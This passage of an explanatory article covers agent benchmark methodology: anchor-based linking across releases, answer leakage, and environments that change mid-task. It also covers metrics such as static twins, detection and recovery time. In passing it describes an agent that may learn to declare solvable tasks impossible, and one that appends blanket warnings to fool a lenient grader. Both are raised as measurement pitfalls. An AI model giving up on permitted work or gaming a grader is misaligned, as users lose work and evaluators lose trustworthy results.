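Rearranging gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. Only differences matter, so the maintainers can set the difficulty of the anchors to zero. The calculation then goes as follows, treating all the tasks within each set as equally hard:

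- A scored 50 percent on the anchors, so its ability is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.
- B scored 65 percent on the anchors, so its ability is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. B's advantage over A is therefore about 0.62.
- A scored 60 percent on release 1. Since ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, the difficulty of release 1 is −0.405.
- On release 1, B's ability would exceed the difficulty by 0.619 + 0.405 = 1.024, which gives P = 0.74.

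The same steps give release 2 a difficulty of 0.418 and A an estimated score of 40 percent on it.

| | Release 1 | Anchors | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 50% | 40% (estimate) |
| Agent B | 74% (estimate) | 65% | 55% |

The assumption of equal difficulty matters a lot. If release 1 consisted of 60 percent trivial tasks and 40 percent impossible ones, B would score 60 percent on it, just like A. Real suites fall between these two extremes. In Claw-Eval-Live's April release, all 13 models passed the same 19 of the 105 tasks and failed the same 27, so the differences between models came from the other 59. With results for each task, maintainers can estimate each task's difficulty instead of giving a whole release one value.

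The number of anchors matters as well. With 30 anchors, the standard error of B's 15-point lead is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 30 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 30) = 0.126,

or 12.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −10 to 40 points, so B might be no better than A. B's estimated score on release 1 could be anywhere from about 50 to 89 percent, even if A's 60 percent is exact.

Comparing the agents task by task usually gives a more precise answer, but 30 anchors are too few even in the best case. Suppose A passes 15 of the 30, and B passes the same 15 and five more. If the agents were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same agent one time in 16, which is just short of the usual standard of one in 20. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true lead of 15 points, maintainers would need about 170 anchors if they compared only the averages, or about 85 if they compared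 task by task and the agents disagreed on a quarter of the tasks.

### How anchors leak

Anchors are more likely to leak than other tasks because maintainers have to keep using them. Each test of a new agent exposes the anchors again, even if they are private. Reuse also gives developers more chances to adjust their agents to the anchors.

If anchor answers leak, a newer agent looks better than it is and the new tasks look harder than they are. Suppose B would have scored 55 percent on the anchors but had seen some of the answers and scored 65 percent. With 30 anchors, that takes only three leaked answers. B's advantage over A is then estimated at 0.62 when it is really 0.20, and its estimated score on release 1 is 74 percent when it should be 65. Its score on release 2 is still 55 percent, so the model overestimates the difficulty of the new tasks.

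Maintainers can limit the damage by replacing the anchors gradually, using some of release 2's new tasks as the anchors for release 3, and so on. But each link between releases adds error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the standard error doubles after four links. With 170 anchors and scores like those of A and B, it would grow from about 0.22 to 0.44, which is large compared with B's advantage of 0.62.

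### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Another way to compare releases is to use agents that took both. If an older agent scores 50 percent on release 1 and 30 percent on release 2, release 2 is harder by ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 0.85. B's 55 percent on release 2 therefore corresponds to about 74 percent on release 1, close to the estimate from the anchors.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, apply this idea to whole benchmarks. Their model is

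score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A benchmark with both easy and hard tasks has a low α, because scores on it rise slowly. This partly avoids the assumption that all the tasks in a set are equally hard.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A program adjusts C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every C and D wouldn't change the predictions, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to zero. They also set its α to 1, which fixes the size of the units. On this scale GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The method requires models with scores on several of the same benchmarks,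 so the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer.

The method's main weakness for a refreshed suite is that it probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores contain little information about how hard the tasks are. Maintainers who rerun old agents on a new release should therefore include some that can pass a fair share of its tasks.

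A single capability number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If release 2 had more programming tasks than release 1, a model that was good at programming could seem to have improved in general. The weighting of benchmarks can also distort the estimates. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A suite with four releases a year would gain influence in the same way if each release counted as a separate benchmark.

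### When renewal against current models stops helping

Some maintainers choose new tasks because current models fail them. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies what happens when developers also train on the new tasks. In its setup, developers train a model on the current data until its error rate on that data is at most ε. People then find the cases the model gets wrong. The next round's data are an equal mix of the starting data and the errors found in every round so far. The final answer is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

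If the starting data represent the real problem well, the first three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε². Suppose ε is 1 percent. The first model's errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can repeat at most 2 percent of them, which is 0.02 percent of all cases. The third model can repeat at most 3 percent of each earlier model's errors. A majority vote of the three models fails only when at least two are wrong, and adding up the overlaps shows that this happens in at most 11ε², or 0.11 percent, of cases.

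Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error can stay at or above ε²/8 no matter how many rounds are added. Models can lose what they learned in earlier rounds because each round's errors become a smaller share of the data as more accumulate. If the target error rate ε is 1 percent, once there are 100 parts in the mix, a model can get one whole part wrong and still meet its target. A more complex design, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of data collection.

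Wrong labels cause trouble much sooner. Suppose 5 percent of cases have random yes-or-no labels, and a model is right about everything else. It will be marked wrong on about half of the randomly labelled cases and no others. If those apparent errors make up half of the next round's data, more than half of that data will have random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the benchmark comes to consist largely of cases that no model can learn.

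They also simulated the process on two standard datasets, one of images and one of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) also reports diminishing returns, in an experiment where crowd workers wrote examples to fool a language model. The workers fooled the model less often as the researchers updated it. The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because the model's performance on separate test data was levelling off.

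The theorems are about the quality of models trained on the renewed data, so they don't limit a suite that developers use only for testing. But wrong labels are still a problem, because choosing tasks that current models fail also selects tasks with wrong answer keys. A suite made only of tasks that current models fail would also not show whether new agents can still do the routine work that old agents could, such as adding up a column of sales for the coffee wholesaler.

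### A workable schedule

Twice a year is a reasonable pace for a suite of office tasks, since each release needs its own audit. A release of 300 tasks might look like this:

| Part | Tasks | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors from earlier releases | 100 | Private | Comparing releases |
| New tasks for scoring | 160 | Private | Main score |
| New examples | 40 | Public | Letting outsiders check the quality |

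Each benchmark release gets a date and a version number, after which its tasks and graders stay fixed. If somebody finds a faulty grader, the maintainers publish a corrected version under a new number and regrade the stored work of earlier agents, instead of quietly changing the old scores. They should choose tasks to match a stated mix of work, including some tasks that current agents can already do. They should also publicly list any task they drop for being too easy.

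Before publishing new tasks, the maintainers run two or three old agents on all of them, with the same scaffolds and budgets as before. At least one agent should use an open-weight model, which the maintainers can store themselves, because companies withdraw their older models. This is affordable even for long tasks. According to Sun and colleagues, one pass through the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam cost about $570 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and about $2,400 for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code.

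The reruns also help check the anchors. In the earlier example, the anchors implied that agent A would score 40 percent on release 2. If A scores 50 percent instead, release 2 is no harder than the anchors, and B's lead on the anchors may come from leaked answers. With 100 anchors, a 10-point discrepancy could still be luck, so it justifies examining the anchors but doesn't prove a leak.

Each new agent's entry should give its raw score on the current release, its estimated score on release 1 with a confidence interval, and its score on the anchors. The maintainers can replace about a third of the anchors at each release and publish the retired ones with their graders. Outsiders can then look for faults in these previously private tasks, and the maintainers can correct the old scores if anyone finds a fault.

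## Building an environment that changes during a task

To test whether an agent notices that the coffee wholesaler's accountant has replaced the March workbook, a designer has to replace it during the run, because refreshing a suite doesn't test this. The replacement has to come at a comparable moment for every agent. A person swapping the file by hand would do it too early for one agent and too late for another, so designers write the change into the environment's software, along with a rule for when it happens.

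### The parts of a changing environment

*ARE* (2025) describes Agents Research Environments, Meta's platform for such simulations and the basis of Gaia2. Each application on the platform, such as email, chat or a calendar, keeps its own data and has tools that either read or change it. A simulated clock runs while the agent works. If the agent chooses to wait, the clock skips to the next event, so a scenario covering several hours can finish in minutes.

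The designer schedules events for a fixed time or relative to other events. An event can also depend on what the agent has done. For example, the simulation cancels a taxi only if the agent has booked one. Some details are not known until the run. A reply to the agent's email needs that email's ID, for example, so the platform finds the agent's email that matches the expected one and fills in its ID.

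A separate rule with three settings controls which events produce a notification. At the lowest setting, only the user's messages do. The middle setting adds events such as new emails and cancelled orders, and the highest adds background changes such as new products in a shop.

In one scenario, the agent uses a chat app to ask the user's mother for the family's streaming password, which it must forward to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for the reply in the chat app, but the mother answers by email. At the middle setting, a notification alerts the agent to the email. At the lowest setting, there is no notification, and the agent has to think of checking the inbox.

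The last part is the verifier. Gaia2's verifier grades only actions that change the environment's state, so an agent loses no marks for checking whether a file is still current. Grading actions also catches mistakes that may not show in the final state, such as an appointment that the agent put in the wrong place and then moved.

With the same starting state and random seed, the environment follows the same rules every time. Two runs can still differ, because the model may act differently and its thinking uses up simulated time.

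### Turning a static task into a changing one

Writing such scenarios by hand is slow. For Gaia2, one annotator wrote each scenario, two others solved it independently and a fourth compared the solutions. DynaWeave, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, automates much of this work. It starts with an existing static task, its environment and its verifier. A language model proposes events that could affect the task. Automated checks and a separate review then remove events that can't run, are implausible or make no difference.

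The events have three sources:

| Source of change | Invented example for the March report |
|---|---|
| The request | The sales manager now wants one page instead of two |
| The environment | The accountant replaces the workbook, or the charting tool stops working |
| Outside information | Head office announces that two sales regions merged on 1 March |

Each event also has a level of visibility. The accountant might email the agent about a new workbook (a "loud" event) or replace the file without telling the agent (a "silent" one). A "partial" event gives only a hint, such as an email mentioning a problem with one of the March orders, and the agent has to investigate.

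DynaWeave can trigger an event in three ways. One is a particular action by the agent. Just after the agent confirms that a hotel room is free, for example, another guest takes it. Another is a virtual clock, which advances by a fixed amount for each action:

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + d(aₖ),

where cₖ is the time before action aₖ and d(aₖ) is the action's simulated duration. If opening a file takes two minutes and drawing a chart takes five, the clock reads seven after both, however long the model spent thinking. The remaining trigger is chance, which gives the event a set probability of happening at each step. Yang and colleagues fix the random seed in advance so that others can repeat the draws.

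Some events can happen only after others. For example, a service can't recover before it has failed. DynaWeave records these dependencies in a graph and lets each event happen at most once. Yang and colleagues used this method to produce 2,095 scenarios in 36 environments, with an average of 1.6 events per scenario.

### Changing the verifier with the task

DynaWeave also has to revise the original verifier. In the earlier example, the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00. A verifier that keeps the old time check would reject a correct booking, and one that drops the check would accept a booking at any time. DynaWeave changes the expected time and leaves the other checks as they are. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly cancels it, so losing the room doesn't affect the time check.

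These revisions apply only if the event happens in that run. An agent that finishes before the user moves the meeting should have booked 15:30. If several events occur, the revisions are applied in the order of the events. When a requirement depends on the timing or order of actions, the verifier also checks the record of the agent's actions.

Before accepting a new verifier, Yang and colleagues check it in three ways:

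| Events | What the verifier receives | Required verdict | A fault this can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Work on the original task | Same as the old verifier's | A revision that applies when nothing has changed |
| On | A solution to the original task | Reject | An event that makes no difference |
| On | An adapted solution | Accept | A check that still demands the old answer |

This is a good minimum, but it tests only one adapted solution, and a verifier could accept that one while rejecting another that is just as good. If the room is taken, for example, the agent might find a different replacement from the one tested. People should still review a sample of real runs, as with any other grader.

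Hui and colleagues used a similar check for STT-Arena. One agent writes a plan assuming nothing will go wrong. A second agent carries it out and confirms that the trigger fires on schedule, the environment changes as intended and the plan fails. This shows that the event matters, but not that another plan would succeed. An automated auditor and human reviewers have to catch tasks that are supposed to be solvable but aren't.

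### The static twin

Switching off the events produces a static twin, which has the same starting files, request, tools and budget as the changing task but no disruption. If an agent fails the changing version, its result on the twin helps show whether the change caused the failure. DynaWeave's first check makes a twin easy to produce, because it already requires the new verifier to give the same result as the old one when no events occur.

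For STT-Arena, Hui and colleagues made static versions of the tasks by removing the triggers and rebuilding the checklists. All four models they compared did worse on the changing tasks, and their ranking changed substantially. However, rebuilding a checklist can leave the changing version with more criteria than the static version, and an agent may then complete fewer changing tasks even if the disruption causes it no trouble. DynaWeave reduces this risk by keeping every check that the event doesn't affect.

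A third version of the task, with an irrelevant event, can also help. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on clinic bookings and insurance claims. Its controls included runs without any change and runs in which the software changed an unrelated clinic session or insurance policy at the moment the relevant change would have occurred. A failure in the runs with an unrelated change may come from a fault in the test itself. If events are announced, this control would also show how much of a drop in scores comes from the distraction of an extra message.

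### Events that agents can't notice or can ignore

A silent event is fair only if the agent can discover it. If the accountant phones the sales manager about the cancelled order and nobody updates the workbook, no agent can report the right total. Even when the information is available, an agent may have little reason to look for it.

In Kadu and colleagues' booking tasks, a clinic session moves to another location after the agent has seen the original one. The updated page is available throughout. Claude Opus 5's success depended heavily on what it saw when it was about to confirm the booking:

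| Shown before confirmation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the new location | 15 of 16 |

On the insurance tasks, where a reimbursement limit changed without notice, the same model completed all 10 without extra help. The instructions for these tasks mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted the model to check the limit again. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so the wording may not fully explain the result. Still, adding "use the latest workbook" to the March brief, rather than only naming the file, changes what the task tests.

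The timing of a silent event also matters. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks in a changing world, agents made about 72 to 95 percent of their queries in the first third of the available time, so many might miss a silent change near the end. That is a weakness if a careful person would check again before submitting, but a suite made up only of late silent events would mostly measure whether agents make that final check.

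An event can also be easy to notice but irrelevant to the answer. Suppose the accountant corrects customers' phone numbers in the workbook. An agent that ignores the new file still submits a correct report, and a careless designer may count this as successful adaptation. Singh and colleagues avoid this by using software to identify an assumption that a successful run relied on, such as a tool's location or a command's behavior, and then break it. The change is certain to affect the method used in that run, but another agent may use a method that doesn't rely on the assumption.

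### Changes that some agents never meet

Suppose the agent in a reference run opens the workbook and adds up the orders by minute seven on the virtual clock, so the designer schedules the accountant's correction for that moment. Another agent spends the first eight minutes reading the rules, the February report and some old emails. The correction is already there when it opens the workbook, so it reports the right total without having to adapt.

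Kadu and colleagues solve this by tying the change to the agent's requests. After the application has shown the old value, the change happens at the agent's next relevant request, and only once. Their software also records separately whether the application sent the page and whether the model received it, though neither record proves that the model took in the value. Before testing any agent, they run one scripted solution that should succeed and others with deliberate weaknesses that should fail.

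Random triggers can give quicker agents an easier test, even with the same settings. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening at each step, an agent that finishes in 5 steps avoids it about 33 percent of the time, while one that takes 15 steps avoids it only 3.5 percent of the time.

In Gaia2's adaptability tasks, something changes only after the agent has completed an initial request and reported to the user. For example, a friend may propose another time for a viewing. The platform can check the initial request and continue only if the agent passed. This avoids finishing runs that have already failed, but some agents never see the change. A low adaptability score may therefore reflect trouble with the initial request.

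Suppose agent A reaches the change in 50 of 100 tasks and completes 40 of those, while agent B reaches it in 90 and completes 54. B leads by 54 percent to 40 if the other tasks earn no credit, but A leads by 80 percent to 60 if they are excluded. Neither comparison is enough alone, because the 50 tasks in which A reached the change may have been easier. Designers should publish both, along with how often each agent reached the change.

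Designers also need a rule for runs in which the event never happened. Kadu and colleagues counted these runs as failures in the insurance tasks and replaced them with new runs in the booking tasks. Either rule can be reasonable. They chose theirs before seeing any results, so they could not later pick whichever rule made the results look better.

### What the clock counts

A test can measure time in actions, in real seconds or in the amount of text a model generates. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, show how much the choice matters. They built 50 web and game tasks with tight time limits, such as winning a live auction, and ran them with three clocks. A wall clock lets the environment continue while the model thinks, and a paused clock stops it. A token clock charges for the tokens (pieces of text) that the model generates before acting:

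Δt = n / κ,

where n is the number of tokens and κ is the number allowed per simulated second. Tang and colleagues set κ to 64, so a model that generates 640 tokens acts ten seconds later. Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, completed 70 percent of tasks with the paused clock, 30 percent with the token clock and 14 percent with the wall clock.

Results measured in real time depend on the company's servers as well as the model. Meta's researchers ran real-time tests but didn't publish the results, because limits on how often they could query the models made the scores impossible to reproduce. By default, their platform pauses while it waits for a model, then advances the clock by the time the model took to generate its response. With a setting that instead advances the clock by one second per action, GPT-5's score on Gaia2's timed tasks at high reasoning effort rose from 0 to 34.4 percent.

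Tokens are a more repeatable measure of thinking time, and *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) offers some support for using them. On DeepSeek's own service, response time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens (R² = 0.9986), at about 0.047 seconds per token. This is about 21 tokens per second, a third of the rate that Tang and colleagues allow. Assigning every model the same token rate therefore removes real differences in speed, which is useful for comparing how models reason but misleading for a buyer who needs a fast agent.

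Counting actions is the most repeatable of the three, but it has its own bias. If every command takes one simulated minute, an agent that opens ten files with one script uses one minute, while an agent that opens them separately uses ten. The second agent may therefore face a change that happens after the first has finished.

The choice of clock should depend on how much speed matters in the task. In the March report, corrections arrive over hours and a few seconds of thinking hardly matter, so a fixed duration for each action is good enough. Speed is part of the job when an agent is buying tickets that sell out in a minute, so a wall clock is appropriate. In that case, the designer should report the provider, the settings and the date of the test.

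### Whether agents can train for the changes

DynaWeave's main purpose is to produce training material. Yang and colleagues had a larger Qwen model work through the 2,095 scenarios, then trained three smaller models to imitate the successful runs. They tested the trained models on two other benchmarks, CostBench, which involves planning travel while prices, preferences or tools change, and ToolMaze, which has tasks in which tools fail or return corrupted results.

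| Model | CostBench completion | Invalid tool calls on CostBench | ToolMaze success, no faults | ToolMaze success, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.0% → 70.3% | 19.8% → 0.2% | 42.5% → 53.3% | 12.1% → 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.4% → 90.8% | 14.0% → 2.5% | 57.3% → 65.0% | 21.3% → 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% → 92.4% | 7.1% → 0.0% | 64.8% → 66.3% | 26.4% → 28.3% |

The smallest model's score on CostBench rose from 3.00 to 70.34 percent after training, but better adaptation may explain only part of the rise. Nearly a fifth of the model's tool calls were invalid before training, and almost none were afterwards. A model that has learned to use tools properly will complete more tasks whether or not anything changes during the task.

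The ToolMaze results suggest the same thing. The tasks without faults serve as a rough static counterpart, and the 2B model improved by about 10 or 11 points both with and without faults. Its success rate with faults rose from 29 to 42 percent of its rate without them, so it may also have become somewhat more robust. This ratio rose much less for the two larger models. Training another copy on undisturbed versions of the same tasks would help separate general improvement from added robustness, but Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

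A different experiment gives better evidence that models learn something about particular kinds of change. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B model on 1,048 runs with all three sources of change, and it completed 87.1 percent of CostBench tasks. When they trained it on the same number of runs but left out changes to the request, it completed 50.4 percent, compared with 72.4 percent with no training. Invalid tool calls were rare in both trained versions (1.3 and 1.4 percent), so they can't explain the difference. The mix of tasks may account for some of it.

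Hui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same kinds of event that STT-Arena uses, and its score rose from 10.57 to 27.17 percent. Much of the gain came from tasks that the disruption makes impossible, where the agent only has to recognise this and tell the user. In the first stage of training, success on those tasks rose from 10 to 61 percent, while the overall score rose by less than 15 points. The model may have become better at recognising impossible tasks, or it may just call more tasks impossible. Counting how often it gives up on solvable tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

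A benchmark with changing environments can become less useful over time, like any other benchmark, because developers can train on its patterns without seeing its tasks. One such pattern is a price that always changes just after the agent checks it. Designers can slow this down by varying when events happen, mixing in tasks where nothing changes and keeping some kinds of event private. To check whether agents have learned the patterns, designers can use the leakage formula for fixed suites, replacing exposed tasks with familiar kinds of event and unexposed tasks with new kinds.

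## Scoring adaptation within one task

A static twin gives the designer two results for each task, one with the outside event and one without. The designer also has a record of what the agent did after the event. Suppose the coffee wholesaler's accountant replaces the March workbook without telling the agent. Five measures can then describe how well the agent adapts:

| Measure | Definition | In the March report |
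|---|---|---|
| Success after the change | Share of changing tasks the agent completes | The report has the corrected total and everything else in the brief |
| Drop from the static twin | Static success rate minus changing success rate | The agent completes the report less often when the workbook changes |
| Static successes retained | Of the tasks the agent completes undisturbed, the share it also completes with the event | An agent that can write the report undisturbed can still write it after the correction |
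| Detection of silent events | Share of unannounced changes the agent finds | The agent reopens the workbook and sees the new total |
| Recovery time | Time or actions between the event and work that meets the current requirements | Minutes from the new workbook to a corrected report |

The measures can disagree, and the drop is the easiest to misread.

### Two agents and 100 pairs

Suppose a strong agent, S, and a weak one, W, attempt 100 tasks in both versions:

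| | Agent S | Agent W |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both versions | 60 | 10 |
| Passes only the static version | 20 | 10 |
| Passes only the changing version | 5 | 10 |
| Passes neither | 15 | 70 |
| Static score | 80% | 20% |
| Changing score | 65% | 20% |
| Drop | 15 points | 0 points |
| Static successes retained | 75% | 50% |

If an agent passes a of the n tasks in both versions, b only in the static version and c only in the changing version, then

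success after the change = (a + c) / n,

drop = (b − c) / n,

static successes retained = a / (a + b).

W failed half of the tasks it had completed undisturbed, but its score didn't fall because it passed ten other tasks that it had failed in the static version. Judged by the drop alone, W is the more adaptable agent, because losses and gains cancel out in the drop. An agent that fails every task in both versions also has a drop of zero.

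The share retained can also mislead on its own, because luck could explain all of W's results. Suppose W has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks and no chance of passing the other 60, whether or not anything changes. On average it would pass 10 tasks in both versions, 10 only in the static version and 10 only in the changing one, which matches its results here. The events would have had no effect, and W would have retained only 50 percent because it is erratic.

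To check for this, the designer can run the static version twice. If W repeats only half of its successes when nothing has changed, it could be expected to retain at most about 50 percent when the events occur. If S repeats 76 of its 80 successes (95 percent), then the events reduced the share it can repeat from 95 to 75 percent, and S would be keeping about 79 percent (75/95) of what it can do reliably.

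S's losses are much harder to attribute to chance. Its results on the static and changing versions differ for 25 tasks, and on 20 of these it passed only the static version. If the events made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4 percent of the time. A buyer would still prefer S because it completes 65 of the changing tasks, compared with 20 for W.

### Faults in the pairs

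*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) used this type of comparison (McNemar's test) on a different kind of pair. The study translated part of Gaia2 into ten languages and compared each agent's results on the same scenarios in English and in translation. Translation adds no new events during a task, but the study shows how paired scores can go wrong.

The size of the drop depends on how many attempts an agent gets and how many must succeed. With a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.0 points lower in translation than in English. The gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. An agent that often needs a second try to cope with a change will look more adaptable if only one attempt has to succeed than if all three do, so designers should choose the rule before they see the results.

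Mistakes in making the second version can also cause part of a drop. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55 percent of Opus 4.7's gap to the agent, 35 percent to faulty translation and 10 percent to the grader. Faulty translation caused 59 percent of the failures in scenarios the agent could do in English but never in translation, compared with only 12 percent in scenarios where it succeeded on some translated attempts.

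Adding an event to a static task can break the task. A faulty event or check tends to make every attempt fail, while an agent's mistakes often vary from one attempt to the next. Designers should therefore start by inspecting the tasks that agents complete without the event but never with it.

### What two averages leave open

Many benchmarks publish only the average score with and without the change. If these averages are P₀ without the change and P₁ with it, the share of tasks the agent passes in both versions is at least P₀ + P₁ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P₀ and P₁. S's averages of 80 and 65 percent show only that it retained between 56 and 81 percent of its static successes. W's averages are consistent with any share from 0 to 100 percent. Publishing the result of each task in both versions would let readers calculate the exact share.

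Averages are still useful when the drop is very large. Yang and colleagues report scores on ToolMaze, the benchmark of failing tools, with no fault and with four kinds of fault. A fault can be temporary or lasting. It can also come with an error message or consist of corrupted output that looks normal:

| Model | No fault | Error message, temporary | Error message, lasting | Corrupted output, temporary | Corrupted output, lasting |
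|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 67.3% | 26.8% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.5 passed only 14 percent of tasks when a tool's output was permanently corrupted, so it retained at most 20 percent of the tasks it had passed without faults. Of the three models, GLM-5.1 had the highest score without faults and the lowest average score with them.

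GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same average over the four kinds of fault (31.2 and 31.1 percent), but DeepSeek-V4-Pro copes better when a tool fails permanently and reports an error, and GPT-5.5 copes better with corrupted output. A company whose software fails with clear error messages might therefore prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while one whose data feeds sometimes contain wrong numbers might prefer GPT-5.5.

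### Detecting silent events

The ToolMaze results also suggest that noticing a problem is a large part of dealing with it. Temporary errors that came with a message hardly hurt GPT-5.5's performance, probably because it could try again. Temporarily corrupted output was nearly as damaging as lasting corruption, perhaps because the agent saw no reason to repeat the call. Corrupted output may also be harder to repair than a failed call, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing error message.

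Designers need to look at the record of the agent's actions as well as its finished work to measure detection directly. In the March report, the agent has to reopen the workbook, recognise that the total has changed and correct everything that depends on it. If it reopens the workbook in half of the runs and corrects the report in 80 percent of those, it will submit the right total in 40 percent of all runs. Another agent might reopen the workbook in every run but correct the report in only 40 percent. Both get the same final score, but a reminder to check the workbook would help only the first agent.

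Reopening a file is also weak evidence by itself that an agent noticed a change, because some agents reread everything before submitting and may still miss it. Designers can instead look for an action that only makes sense if the agent knows about the change, such as replacing the old total in the chart.

The static twin helps catch false alarms. Suppose an agent ends every report with a warning that the sales figures may have changed. A lenient grader could count the warning as detecting the accountant's correction, even if the agent never opened the new workbook. The agent gives the same warning in the twin, where nobody has touched the file. The designer should report both how often the agent responds to a real change and how often it responds when nothing has changed.

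### Recovery time

Suppose the accountant replaces the workbook at minute 7 on the virtual clock. The agent reopens it at minute 19, and the report has the right total at minute 31. The recovery time is 24 minutes, of which the agent spent 12 working from the old file and 12 on repairs. Publishing the two parts separately helps because more frequent checking would shorten only the first.

Runs in which the agent never recovers have no recovery time, and leaving them out of the average can reward failure. Suppose agent A recovers within 10 minutes on 60 tasks, takes 30 minutes on another 30 and never recovers on the last 10. Agent B recovers within 10 minutes on the same 60 tasks and fails the rest. If each recovery takes the full 10 or 30 minutes, A's average is 16.7 minutes and B's is 10. B looks faster only because it never fixed the harder problems. A better measure is the share of tasks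 on which the agent has recovered by a given time:

| Time since the event | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 60% |

Recovery can be expensive even when it succeeds, and an agent's completion rate may not reveal this. CostBench, the travel-planning benchmark, measures how much more an agent's tool calls cost than the best possible solution. In Yang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o completed 90.3 percent of tasks with a cost gap of 1.18, while GLM-5.1 completed 93.2 percent with a gap of 0.03. About a fifth of GPT-4o's calls were invalid.

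### ClawMark's several-day tasks

ClawMark gives agents 100 office tasks that each last two to six simulated workdays, with an average of 3.6. The agent works with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and spreadsheets. Each morning it receives a message announcing some of what has changed since the day before. On average, slightly under half of the changes in a task are unannounced.

In one ClawMark task, the agent spends six days handling an insurance claim for a fire. Between two of those days, a sensor log from the warehouse appears, the values in the rate table change and the access log gets a new entry, all without notice. An agent that relies on the table it read the day before will use the wrong rates. Because changes arrive between days, ClawMark tests whether an agent checks its information again when it resumes work. It doesn't test whether the agent notices changes made during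 the day's work.

*ClawMark* (April 2026) compares seven models' scores day by day on the 73 tasks that last exactly three days. The scores are weighted partial scores:

| Model | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 69.0 | Below 80.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.4 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 66.4 | Below 68.2 |
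| Kimi K2.5 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.9 |

The first outside changes arrive on day 2, and six of the seven models did worse that day. The benchmark's designers conclude that these changes put agents under broad stress. That may well be right, but the tasks have no static versions to compare against, and day 2 differs from day 1 in other ways. The work itself may be harder, the agent has more earlier material to keep track of, and a mistake from day 1 can spoil later work.

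Some of the work on day 2 consists of dealing with what arrived overnight, so removing the changes would not always make a good twin. An alternative is to supply the later information from the start. For the March report, the agent would get the accountant's corrected workbook at the beginning and produce the same final report without having to revise anything. If Opus 4.6 scored 73 on day 2 of such a version, about 8 points of its fall from 80.6 to 69.0 would come from harder work and 4 from having to adapt.

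Comparing the models with each other is a little more informative, since all seven had the same work on both days. Opus 4.6 lost over 11 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.8, so something about day 2 affected Opus more, possibly the changes or the longer history. Each model ran only once, so the small shifts in Gemini's and Qwen's scores could easily be luck. The six drops in score aren't independent evidence, because every model faced the same 73 tasks.

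Most models' scores had recovered only slightly by day 3. Sonnet 4.6 regained 1.6 of the 10.5 points it had lost, while Kimi K2.5 regained 3.7 of 6.0. Day 3 has its own work and can bring further changes, so these figures don't show how long recovery takes. To measure recovery, the designers would have to grade the same requirement on both days, for example by checking whether an agent that used the old rates on day 2 had corrected its calculation by day 3.

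The benchmark's individual checks are better evidence that silent changes cause trouble for agents. Agents failed 56.5 percent of the checks for silent changes, compared with 31.6 percent of all checks. They also failed 53.6 percent of the checks on whether they entered their results in the right system. A failed silent-change check may therefore mean that the agent never saw the change, or that it saw it but didn't save the correction.

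The 56.5 percent figure comes from only 45 checks, each applied to all seven models. The designers classified checks by name, and 72 percent of the results came from checks that fit no general category. Some of those checks probably also depend on silent changes, since the design requires at least one check for each silent change. Testing matched pairs of tasks, with the same change announced in one version and silent in the other, would show how much the lack of notice affects scores.

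### Gaia2's splits

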